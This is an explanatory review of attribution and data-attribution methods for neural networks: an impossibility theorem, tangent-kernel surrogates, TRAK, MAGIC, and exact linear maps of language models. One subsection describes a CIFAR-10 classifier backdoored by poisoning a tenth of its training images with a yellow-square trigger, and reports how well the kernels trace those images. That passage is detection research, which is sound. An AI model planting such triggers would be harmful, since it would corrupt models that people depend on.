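A perfect rule has A = B = 1. Tossing a coin gives A = B = 0.5, and any rule that ignores the scores has A + B = 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can do better:

A + B ≤ 1

The theorem requires two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of feature values the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The possible models must include functions that follow either hypothesis inside this range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

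### Two functions with the same score

An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1.5. The function f(x) = x is 0 at the baseline and 1.5 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1.5. A second function rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at x = 1.25, then falls with slope -2. At 1.5 it has fallen by 0.5, so its output is 1.5 and the feature again gets a score of 1.5.

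When the input increases to 1.6, the first function rises to 1.6 and the second falls to 1.3. If x were income, the two applicants would get the same explanation, although only one of them should try to earn more.

The reverse can also happen. For example, a function could fall steadily from 3 at x = 0 to 1.25 at x = 1.25 and equal x from there on. Around x = 1.5 it is identical to f(x) = x, but its score there is 1.5 - 3 = -1.5.

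The general proof follows the same plan:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input and any score φ. Consider a model that depends on this one feature only. By linearity and completeness, the feature's score is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
2. Bend the function outside the range in question until the baseline output gives a score of φ. Nothing changes near the input.
3. Do this for both hypotheses with the same φ. The rule sees the same score for both models, so it chooses the second hypothesis with the same probability r each time. Then A is at most 1 - r and B is at most r, and their sum is at most 1.

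The theorem concerns what people can infer from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

Some people do draw these inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trial eligibility rules that interpreted a Shapley value near zero as meaning that the rule had no effect on the trial's overall result.

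### Experiments on eight data sets

The theorem does not show whether trained networks behave as badly as the functions in its proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network.

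To find the right answers, they raised and lowered one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether the scores could predict if raising the feature would help more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually responsive to the feature. The first question matters to someone who wants a different decision from the model, and the second to someone checking whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

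SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The image result is weak evidence about whether maps mark the right regions, because the test changed one pixel at a time, for ten sampled pixels, and a single pixel seldom has much effect on an image classifier's output. The tabular results are more damaging, because people do ask what would happen if one entry on a form were different.

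### How far the theorem reaches

The main limitation of the theorem is that A and B are worst cases. A single pair of models is enough to bring their sum down to 1, and a user may never encounter either model. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that errors can also be common on average. For f(x) = a·x² - x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and baselines whose average is 0 and average square is 0.6, the score is 0.4a - 1 and the slope is 2a - 1. They have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

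The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. In the example, the gradients at 1.5 are 1 and -2, which distinguishes the two functions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail even for arbitrarily small changes, because their scores also depend on what the model does far away at the baseline.

The gradient is reliable only for small changes, and how small depends on the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's behaviour on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, since the function's slope may change immediately away from the point. The gradient becomes informative when it and the curvature have low enough upper bounds. SHAP is likewise uninformative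 for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

A limit on curvature therefore helps with both problems in this section. Suppose that the slope at the input is 1 and the second derivative stays between -4 and 4. Raising the input by 0.1 must then raise the output by at least 0.1 - 4 × 0.1²/2 = 0.08. The slope also changes by at most 0.4 over that distance, so an attacker could not reverse its sign.

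*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as a result about complex functions with many linear pieces, and proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features together. The contrast between complex and simple functions is somewhat overstated, since the second function in the example above has only two pieces.

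Correlated features also cause disagreement between models. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if two features carry interchangeable information, some nearly optimal models will rank the first higher and others will rank the second higher. So a ranking that is faithful to each model cannot always stay the same when a developer retrains the model.

### Querying the model instead

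Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, a user can try n random values in that range and conclude that it matters if the output ever changes. If the feature has no effect, this test is always right. If it has an effect of at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, the test detects it with probability

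1 - (1 - 2ε/(Lδ))^n

L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change, so the output cannot rise to ε and fall back within a range too narrow for the trials to detect. With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, each trial has a 20% chance of finding the effect, so 10 trials find it 89% of the time and 20 trials 99%. The impossibility theorem still applies to complete and linear methods when L is known, because the functions in its proof can also have a limited slope.

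The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model with L = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, more than 90% of the time, a 1% change in output caused by a 5% change in the pixels. That is feasible for one suspected watermark but not for every group of pixels in a photograph. The guarantee also requires a valid value of L for the network.

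## Image and text classifiers explained by a tangent kernel

Running a model on altered inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, can show that it responds to a watermark, but not which training images caused this. The tangent kernel helps identify those images. It compares the weight gradients for two inputs to measure how much a small training step on one changes the output for the other.

### One step of gradient descent

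Let f(x) be one output of a network, and let θ be the list of its weights and biases. Suppose that training takes one step on a single example x'. The loss ℓ measures the error on that example, and gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces it fastest. By the chain rule, the step is

Δθ = -η × ℓ' × ∇f(x')

Here η is the learning rate, ℓ' is the slope of the loss with respect to the output f(x'), and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If the step is small, the output for another input x changes by about

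Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ = -η × ℓ' × K(x, x')

where K is the tangent kernel:

K(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x') = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p × ∂f(x')/∂θ_p

The kernel is large when the two outputs depend strongly on the same weights in the same direction, so a correction to one carries over to the other. If the kernel is zero, a small step on x' has almost no effect on f(x). When a step uses many examples, their effects add up.

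The two-unit network has eight parameters: four hidden weights, two hidden biases and two output weights. The table gives the slope of the output with respect to each parameter at two inputs. At (0.5, 0.25) the second hidden unit is inactive, so the slopes for its parameters are zero.

| Weight or bias | Slope at (1, 1) | Slope at (0.5, 0.25) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, weight on x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
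| Unit 1, weight on x2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unit 1, bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2, both weights and bias | -1 each | 0 each | 0 |
| Output weight of unit 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Output weight of unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to a kernel value of 3.25. The gradient with respect to the inputs is zero at (1, 1), but the gradient with respect to the weights is not, so training on one example can still change this saturated output.

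A step of 0.01 along the gradient at (0.5, 0.25) changes the first unit's weights to 1.005 and 1.0025, its bias to 0.01 and its output weight to 1.0075. The output at (1, 1) becomes 1.0075 × 2.0175 - 1 = 1.0326, close to the kernel's forecast of 1 + 0.01 × 3.25 = 1.0325. With a step of 1, the output becomes 1.75 × 3.75 - 1 = 5.56, but the forecast is only 4.25. The forecast is too low because the hidden and output weights multiply each other, so increasing both raises the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. After this step, the kernel's value for the same two inputs also rises from 3.25 to 13.09.

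### Very wide networks

A kernel that changes at every training step cannot describe the whole run. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stays constant throughout training in infinitely wide networks. They considered fully connected networks with random initial weights, and divided the sum entering each unit by the square root of the width of the previous layer. As the hidden layers grow wider, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed function that does not depend on the particular random weights. Each hidden unit changes less during training as the width grows, but the small changes across many units together still alter the output.

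The proof that the kernel stays constant assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, though Jacot and colleagues think the result does not strictly need this assumption.

With a fixed kernel and squared error as the loss, training amounts to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from similarities to known examples. When training is complete, the output is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ_i a_i × K(x, x_i)

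where f₀ is the untrained network and the x_i are the training examples. The coefficients a_i are the ones that make the formula give the correct label for every training example. In such a network, every prediction is exactly the initial output plus one term per training example, which is a complete explanation in terms of the training data.

For example, suppose the two-unit network had a fixed kernel and was trained only on (0.5, 0.25), with a label of 0.85. Its output there would have to rise by 0.1 to match the label. The kernel of (0.5, 0.25) with itself is 1.875, so the coefficient is 0.1/1.875 = 0.053. The kernel of (0.5, 0.25) with (1, 1) is 3.25, so the output at (1, 1) would rise by 0.053 × 3.25 = 0.17, which is more than the rise at the training example.

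### A surrogate for a trained network

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, apply this idea to ordinary networks, whose kernels change during training. They compute the empirical kernel from the trained weights and fit a surrogate model that uses it to imitate the network.

The full kernel is too large for this. A classifier has one logit per class, each with its own gradient, so the kernel has an entry for every pair of classes as well as every pair of images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this would take more than 1.8 terabytes of memory, according to Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*. Engel and colleagues therefore use a trace kernel, which compares only gradients of the same class and adds up the results:

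κ(x, x') = Σ_c g_c(x) · g_c(x') / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g(x')‖)

Here g_c is the gradient of the logit for class c with respect to the weights, and ‖g‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining these gradients for all classes. Dividing by the lengths keeps the kernel between -1 and 1 and gives identical inputs a similarity of 1. The two-unit network has only one output, so its trace kernel for the two inputs above is 3.25/√(11 × 1.875) = 0.72.

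The surrogate's logit for class c is a weighted sum of similarities to all N training examples, plus a constant:

s_c(x) = Σ_i W_ci × κ(x, x_i) + b_c

A standard fitting program chooses the weights W and constants b from the same images and labels that trained the network. The attribution to training example x_i is its term in this sum plus an equal share of the constant:

A_c(x, x_i) = W_ci × κ(x, x_i) + b_c/N

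These scores add up to the surrogate's logit rather than the network's, but this property otherwise resembles completeness for saliency maps.

### How closely the surrogate follows the network

To measure faithfulness, Engel and colleagues compared the probabilities that the network and the surrogate gave to the correct class of each test example. Their measure is Kendall's τ, which checks whether the two models put each pair of examples in the same order:

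τ = (pairs in the same order - pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 when the two models produce identical orders and 0 when they order half the pairs the same way. In eight settings, τ ranged from 0.70 for MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on CIFAR-10 to 0.88 for a small convolutional network that separates two kinds of clothing. A τ of 0.70 means that the two models order 85% of pairs the same way, and 0.88 means 94%. The surrogate's accuracy was always within 2.2 percentage points of the network's.

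One setting used BERT to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and computing its trace kernel took 1,200 hours on a graphics processor. A version that needs less computation uses random projection, which replaces each gradient of millions of numbers with 10,240 random combinations of them and approximately preserves inner products. The version that needs the least computation also adds up all the logits before taking the gradient, so each input needs only one gradient. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that without the projection, the error from adding up the logits shrinks as the network gets wider, but only for networks with their initial random weights.

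| Kernel | ResNet18, τ | ResNet18, time | BERT, τ | BERT, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace kernel | 0.776 | 389 hours | 0.809 | 1,200 hours |
| Projected trace kernel | 0.737 | 1.12 hours | 0.800 | 22 minutes |
| Projected kernel of summed logits | 0.407 | 7.4 minutes | 0.72 | 12 minutes |

The projected trace kernel is almost as faithful as the full one and hundreds of times faster. Summing the logits saves more time but gives a much worse surrogate on ResNet18.

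### Tracing poisoned images

Engel and colleagues also tested the kernels on a network with a planted trigger, like those of Casper and colleagues. They poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images by adding a yellow square and changing the label to one target class. For each test image, with or without the square, they found the five training images with the highest kernel similarity and flagged the test image if at least three were poisoned.

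With the trace kernel, this rule flagged every poisoned test image, and 99.99% of the images it flagged were poisoned. A kernel that compares only the activations of the last hidden layer failed the test. Because the poisoned training images are the known cause of the network's behaviour, this is good evidence that the trace kernel can find training examples responsible for a prediction.

The test is only weak evidence about the surrogate, though, because the rule uses similarities and not the fitted weights W. Without the division by gradient lengths, the trace kernel did almost equally well at catching poisoned images (99.97%), although its surrogate's τ was only 0.344 on clean images and 0.125 on poisoned ones. Every poisoned image also contains the same square, so these images are probably easier to group together than the examples behind an ordinary prediction.

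### Credit spread over thousands of examples

Engel and colleagues found that a few training images never dominated the total contribution in the predictions they examined. For a photograph of a dog, the "dog" logit came from small contributions by thousands of training images, and the highest-scoring ones accounted for little of it. The common practice of explaining a prediction by showing the few highest-scoring training images can therefore be misleading.

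They think this even spread results from dividing by gradient lengths, which stops examples with large gradients from dominating. Without the division, the middle half of the scores lay much closer together. The spread therefore depends partly on the chosen kernel, and does not prove that the network relies equally on thousands of examples.

The attribution scores may not be unique. The kernel that needs the least computation describes each image by 10,240 numbers, but the surrogate for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 weights per class. These weights affect the output only through 10,240 sums, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same surrogate output on every image. Each set gives different attributions, and which set is used depends on the fitting program.

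### Whether the surrogate has the network's reasons

Two models that learn the same task from the same labels will agree to some extent even if they work differently. Engel and colleagues give the example of two independent two-class classifiers that are both almost always right. Comparing the probabilities they give to one fixed class yields a τ of about 0.5, because both models rank nearly all members of that class above the rest. The main experiments mostly avoid this effect by using the probability of the correct class. But a blurred photograph may lower that probability for any classifier, so some agreement could still come from the difficulty of the images.

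The surrogate is trained on the true labels, not on the network's outputs. When Engel and colleagues fitted it to the outputs instead, its agreement with the network (τ) fell from 0.776 to 0.44 for ResNet18 and from 0.809 to 0.50 for BERT. They suggest that true labels work better because the surrogate and the network then solve the same problem. If so, part of the agreement comes from the shared task rather than from how well the kernel describes the particular network.

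Comparing two models' errors is more informative than comparing their accuracy, because models with the same accuracy can fail on different images. For ResNet18, Engel and colleagues found that both models gave the same wrong answer on 75% of the images that either got wrong. For the network trained on poisoned data, the figure was only 44% on clean images.

A surrogate can also match a network on ordinary test images but respond differently to small changes in them. Engel and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and built similar surrogates from their tangent kernels. The surrogates were much more vulnerable than the networks to images altered to cause errors. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that a surrogate reaches its predictions in the same way as the network, and say that this assumption needs testing for each new pair of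 models.

### Networks that change their kernel

The wide-network theorem justifies the surrogate only when the network's kernel is nearly constant, and many real networks do not meet this condition. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, compared standard image classifiers with linearised versions. Each linearised version is the network's linear approximation around its initial random weights, so its kernel is fixed. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly.

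| Network and data | Full network | Linearised network |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider, MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet, ten kinds of snake | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider, ten kinds of snake | 57.0% | 39.2% |

The gap shrinks with width, as the theory predicts, but remains large on the harder tasks. Samarin and colleagues attribute it to feature learning, in which the hidden layers adapt to the data. Part of the gap may simply come from having too few parameters, since the linearised networks also did badly on their training images. The linearised LeNet has about 60,000 parameters, too few to fit arbitrary targets for 50,000 images with ten outputs each.

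Extreme width may not be enough either. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, 2023) tested whether the weight gradients stay nearly constant close to the initial weights, as a proof about fast training requires. A network with one hidden layer of 10 million units and only 16 training examples still violated this condition. The condition is strict, so violating it does not show how poor a kernel surrogate would be.

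Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, measured how the kernel changes during training. It became better aligned with the labels, meaning that its values for pairs with the same label rose relative to those for pairs with different labels. This usually helped the network fit its training data quickly. On some artificial tasks, however, the kernel adapted too closely to the training labels, and the linearised network did better on new images than the real network. Linearised networks also helped predict which of several tasks would be harder for a real network, even when the two networks' accuracies were very different.

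These findings help explain why Engel and colleagues' surrogate works as well as it does. Its kernel comes from the trained network and already contains the features that the network learned. But a training image can also affect a prediction by helping to shape those features, which determine all the similarities, and the surrogate's formula does not attribute this effect to the image. In the two-unit network, one large step on (0.5, 0.25) raised that example's kernel value with (1, 1) from 3.25 to 13.09. A surrogate fitted afterwards would treat 13.09 as fixed, although the step on this example produced most of that value.

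How much this matters depends on how the network was trained. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lazy" regime, in which the hidden layers hardly change and the fixed kernel is accurate, and a "rich" regime, in which the network learns features. Scaling down a network's output before training pushes it towards the rich regime, and scaling it up pushes it towards the lazy one. Even very wide networks can learn features if the output is scaled down enough. The review, which Jacot co-wrote, concludes that the limit he and his colleagues studied in 2018 is probably not the right one for understanding such networks. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a specific task) is close to linear. A fixed kernel may therefore describe Engel and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models better than image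 classifiers trained from scratch.

### Influence functions and TRAK

Engel and colleagues never tested the effect of retraining a network without the highest-scoring examples. Another group of methods estimates this effect and can give quite different scores. For example, if the training data contain two identical copies of a photograph, both may closely resemble the test image, but removing one changes little because the other remains.

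An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example from gradients alone. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) gives the usual formula:

influence of example i = gᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g is the weight gradient of the quantity being explained, g_i is the weight gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If H were the identity matrix and g the gradient of a logit, the formula would reduce to the tangent kernel times the slope of the loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. Removing one example has less effect when the others already constrain the weights tightly, as the second copy of the photograph does.

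The formula works well for simple models such as linear regression, whose training loss is convex. Deep networks usually have more complicated losses, and their Hessians are very large. ResNet-50 has 25 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 625 trillion entries.

TRAK (tracing with the randomly projected after kernel) makes this calculation feasible. It linearises the trained network in its weights, projects each gradient to a much shorter list φ, and then uses a formula for the effect of leaving out one example in a linear model. In its simplified form, the score is

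ℓ'_i × φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x_i)

where ℓ'_i is the slope of the loss on example i, and Φ contains the projected gradients of all the training examples. TRAK then averages the scores over several trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a cheaper alternative to datamodels, which retrain a network on many random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression from the presence of each example to the output.

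Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed the error from each of these steps. The leave-one-out formula adds little error, but linearisation can cause errors as large as the influence itself, and a severe projection can also distort the scores. TRAK's ranking of training examples can therefore differ considerably from the true ranking. It still separates examples with a very large influence from those with a small one, so it may identify the few most important examples correctly but rank the rest unreliably. The main theorems assume fewer weights than training examples, which is not true of many image classifiers.

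### The removal test

Researchers can check these forecasts directly by removing data and retraining. The standard version of this test works as follows:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of the examples.
2. Use the attribution scores to forecast the loss on a test example after training on each subset.
3. Train a network on each subset and measure the actual loss.
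4. Calculate the rank correlation between the forecasts and the measured losses.

A perfect ranking scores 1. The scores are meant to predict the effect of retraining, so retraining does not confuse the result as it did in the pixel-removal tests.

Chance still makes prediction difficult, because networks trained on the same data differ in their random initial weights and in the order of their training examples. Older methods therefore predict the average result over many training runs. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead predict how one particular network would have turned out if some training data had been removed. They keep the initial weights and data order the same, so any change must come from the removed data.

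### MAGIC and exact influence

MAGIC multiplies the loss on each training example i by a number w_i, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is removed. The output of the trained network is then a function F of all these numbers, and a linear approximation forecasts the effect of changing them:

F(w) ≈ F(1) + Σ_i (w_i - 1) × ∂F/∂w_i

Here F(1) is the output when every w_i is 1. Earlier methods approximate the slopes ∂F/∂w_i, usually from the network's final weights. MAGIC calculates them exactly by working backwards through the whole training run, starting with the slope of the output with respect to the final weights. At each step, it calculates how much each example in the batch contributed to the output through that step, then how the output depends on the network's weights before that step. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions. Unlike the kernel surrogate,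 MAGIC accounts for how early examples affect the features that the network later uses.

The two-unit network shows what "exact" means here. Suppose that its training consists of the single step of 0.01 on (0.5, 0.25) described above. If w multiplies the loss on this example, the output at (1, 1) is

F(w) = (1 + 0.0075w) × (2 + 0.0175w) - 1

At w = 1 the output is 1.0326 and the slope is 0.0328, so the linear forecast of the output after removing the example is 0.9999, compared with a true value of 1. With a step of 1, the output is 5.56 and the slope is 5.88, so the forecast is -0.31. The slope is exact in both cases, but the linear forecast is inaccurate when removing the example changes the output a lot.

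Ilyas and Engstrom found the same pattern in real networks. They compared MAGIC with two existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (which approximates the Hessian). When they removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC's predictions for a ResNet-9 had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured losses, while the existing methods reached only 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the other two did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss correctly, while the other two were wrong by more than a factor of ten. MAGIC's correlations fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%.

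The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to TRAK, which averages over several networks and so is not designed to predict one particular training run. The test also removes examples at random, so it does not show that the forecasts would hold if someone removed all the most influential examples at once, which could change the network much more.

Ilyas and Engstrom also require training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the numbers w_i cause only small changes in the slopes. Many standard training procedures must be modified to meet this condition. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the calculation from there, but MAGIC then cannot measure the influence of the data used in those first steps.

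Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network, or about 15 minutes for the ResNet-9. This scores all 50,000 training images at once, and for a single prediction it is 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. However, MAGIC has to repeat the calculation for every prediction, while TRAK and EK-FAC need little extra computation for additional ones. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to address this by recovering the influence of every training example on many predictions together.

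Researchers are applying the exact method, MAGIC, to other kinds of training. *GUILD* (2026) uses it to measure how each recorded demonstration affects the performance of a robot trained by imitation, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses it to trace how a model acquires a capability during training. To check its scores, *MathaMAGICal* retrains from a saved point with the data in the same order, so that retraining measures the quantity the scores predict.

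## A language model's prediction written as a single linear map

The tangent kernel linearises a network in its weights. Linearising a large language model in its inputs instead can reproduce its output exactly for a single prompt. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) wrote the output as a sum of matrix products, one for each word or piece of a word in the prompt. The matrices therefore seem to give an exact attribution for models with billions of weights.

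A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, each embedding has 3,072 numbers. The model's layers transform these embeddings and produce an output embedding, which the model compares with its vocabulary to predict the next token.

### Networks without biases

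The method started with ReLU networks that have no biases. Once we know which units are active, each ReLU just multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the network is a chain of matrix multiplications, and we can multiply the matrices together into one. The result is the Jacobian J, a table of slopes with a row for each output and a column for each input. It reproduces the output exactly:

y = J(x) · x

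This equation doesn't hold when the network has biases. At (1, 1), the two-unit network has slopes of (0, 0), so the right-hand side is 0, but the output is 1. The missing 1 comes from the second unit's bias of -1, which the output layer multiplies by -1. Many language models have no biases in their linear layers, so they don't have this discrepancy.

### Freezing gates, normalisation and attention

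Language models also contain operations that a ReLU network lacks. Golden's method relies on the fact that each one multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input:

- **Normalisation** divides a list of numbers by a measure of their spread: norm(x) = x / √var(x). Golden treats the denominator as a constant.
- **Gates** control how much of a number passes through. One common type is Swish(x) = x × sigmoid(βx), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Golden holds the sigmoid constant.
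- **Attention** moves information between tokens: softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V. Here Q, K and V are three linear transformations of the embeddings, and d is the length of the lists being compared. The softmax turns comparisons between Q and K into weights that add up to 1. Golden freezes these weights and keeps V as a linear function of the input.

With these terms fixed at their values for one prompt, only additions and matrix multiplications remain. The output embedding is therefore

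y = Σ_i J⁺_i · x_i

where x_i is the embedding of token i and J⁺_i is its matrix. Golden calls these matrices the "detached" Jacobian, because the software ignores the frozen terms when it computes slopes. The model's own output does not change. Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt, which determined the frozen values.

Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reported an error of about one part in a million with 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, the error fell below one part in ten trillion, as expected if rounding were the only cause. The ordinary Jacobian, which includes the slopes of the gates, normalisation and attention,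 gave a result far from the model's output.

The equation follows from algebra and would also hold for a model with random weights, so the tiny error confirms that the code is correct but is not evidence of what the model learned.

Computing all the matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B.

### An exact output with the wrong slope

A linear map that reproduces a model's output at one input may not predict how the output changes when the input does. Take a single gate, f(x) = x × sigmoid(x), at x = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.881. Freezing the sigmoid at that value gives the map 0.881x, which matches f at x = 2 but has a slope of 0.881, while the true derivative is 1.091.

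| | x = 2 | x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 1.762 | 1.871 |
| Frozen map | 1.762 | 1.850 |
| Forecast from the derivative | 1.762 | 1.871 |

The frozen map predicts too small a rise because it keeps the gate fixed, although the gate opens further as x increases. The derivative includes this effect, but multiplying it by the input gives 1.091 × 2 = 2.182 instead of 1.762. For the same reason, the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce a language model's output.

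The frozen map can even predict a change in the wrong direction. At x = -2 its slope is 0.119, but the true slope is -0.091. Raising x to -1.9 lowers the output from -0.238 to -0.247, while the frozen map predicts a rise to -0.226.

The frozen slope is the average slope between 0 and x, so for a single gate it gives the same score as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0. It correctly predicts that the output will fall by 1.762 if x goes from 2 to 0. This doesn't hold for a whole language model, because setting one token's embedding to zero would also change the gates, normalisation and attention weights that process the other tokens.

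Golden acknowledges that the matrices are accurate only for the prompt that produced them, but thinks this matters less for language models because their inputs always come from a fixed vocabulary, so there is no need to know what happens at points very close to the embedding of "bridge", for example. However, people do want to know what would happen if the prompt contained a different word. Changing a word alters the input much more, and the matrices cannot predict the effect of that either.

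### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention weights gives no credit to an input for directing attention. For example, suppose that p determines whether a model copies a or b:

output = g × a + (1 - g) × b, with g = sigmoid(10p)

A softmax over two scores works the same way. If p = 1, a = 5 and b = 3, then g is almost exactly 1 and the output is 5. The frozen map attributes all of the output to a and none to p, even though changing p to -1 changes the output to 3.

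In a language model, one word can similarly determine which other word the model attends to. The matrices show what information the model passed along, but not why it attended to the other word. Attribution graphs, which trace a prompt through a model's internal features, usually hold attention fixed in the same way.

### Reading the singular vectors

To interpret the matrices, Golden used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

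J⁺_i = Σ_k s_k × u_k v_kᵀ

Each part measures how strongly the input points in the direction v_k, multiplies the result by the singular value s_k, and produces an output in the direction u_k. Golden translated each v_k into the tokens with the most similar embeddings, and each u_k into the tokens that the model would predict from it.

For the Marin prompt, Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first". The input directions corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to other words with no clear connection to the prompt.

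Golden also applied the method to the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers gave unintelligible tokens. Words such as "bridge" and "highway" appeared clearly by layer 25, and the predicted word, "only", became prominent later.

The largest singular value was usually much larger than the others. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give 102/100 = 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Golden concludes that language models work in very low-dimensional spaces. This is true of the frozen matrices, but the number of directions in which the output can move depends on the true slopes.

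The secondary directions gave less obvious results. For the phrase "The broken", one in Qwen 3 4B corresponded to the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. Golden found foreign words related to the prompt in Qwen's secondary directions for 38 of the 100 phrases, but rarely in Llama's. This might show that Qwen uses concepts shared between languages, but this interpretation depends on a person finding meaning in lists of words.

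### Other maps with the same output

Even maps that freeze parts of the model can differ, depending on which parts they freeze. Llama 3's SwiGLU gate multiplies two transformed copies of the input, Swish(a) × b. At a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 1.762 × 3 = 5.285. Golden freezes Swish(a), which attributes the whole output to b. Freezing b and the sigmoid inside Swish(a) would instead attribute it all to a, and the map would still reproduce the output exactly.

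*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar freedom in image networks. It builds a linear explanation from a chosen subset of the hidden units, so different subsets give different explanations of the same input. In the two-unit network, keeping only the first unit gives slopes of (1, 1), while keeping both gives (0, 0).

A matrix can also reproduce the output without using anything from inside the model. For a prompt of n tokens, let

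M_i = y x_iᵀ / (n × ‖x_i‖²)

Multiplying M_i by x_i gives y/n, so the n products add up to y. Each matrix has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its input direction corresponds to token i and its output direction to the model's prediction. Exact reconstruction, low rank and recognisable leading words are therefore not enough to show that a matrix describes the model's reasoning.

Golden's matrices contain more than this because they come from the model's actual operations. Researchers could use the secondary directions and the differences between layers to form hypotheses about a prediction. With the gates and attention fixed at their values for the original prompt, the matrices also give the exact contribution of each token's embedding to the output. Neither use establishes what would happen if the prompt changed.

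### Steering as a test

Golden did test the matrices by intervening in a model. The matrices came from the phrase "The Golden Gate", after which the model predicts "Bridge". Golden applied them to a different prompt and mixed the result into an intermediate layer:

new activation = λ × f(x_new) + (1 - λ) × J⁺(x_steer) · x_new

Here f(x_new) is the layer's normal output for the new prompt, J⁺(x_steer) contains the matrices for the steering phrase, and λ sets the balance between the two. Qwen 3 8B then continued the prompt "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B put the bridge into a sentence about a trip to the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B turned it into the title of a Broadway show.

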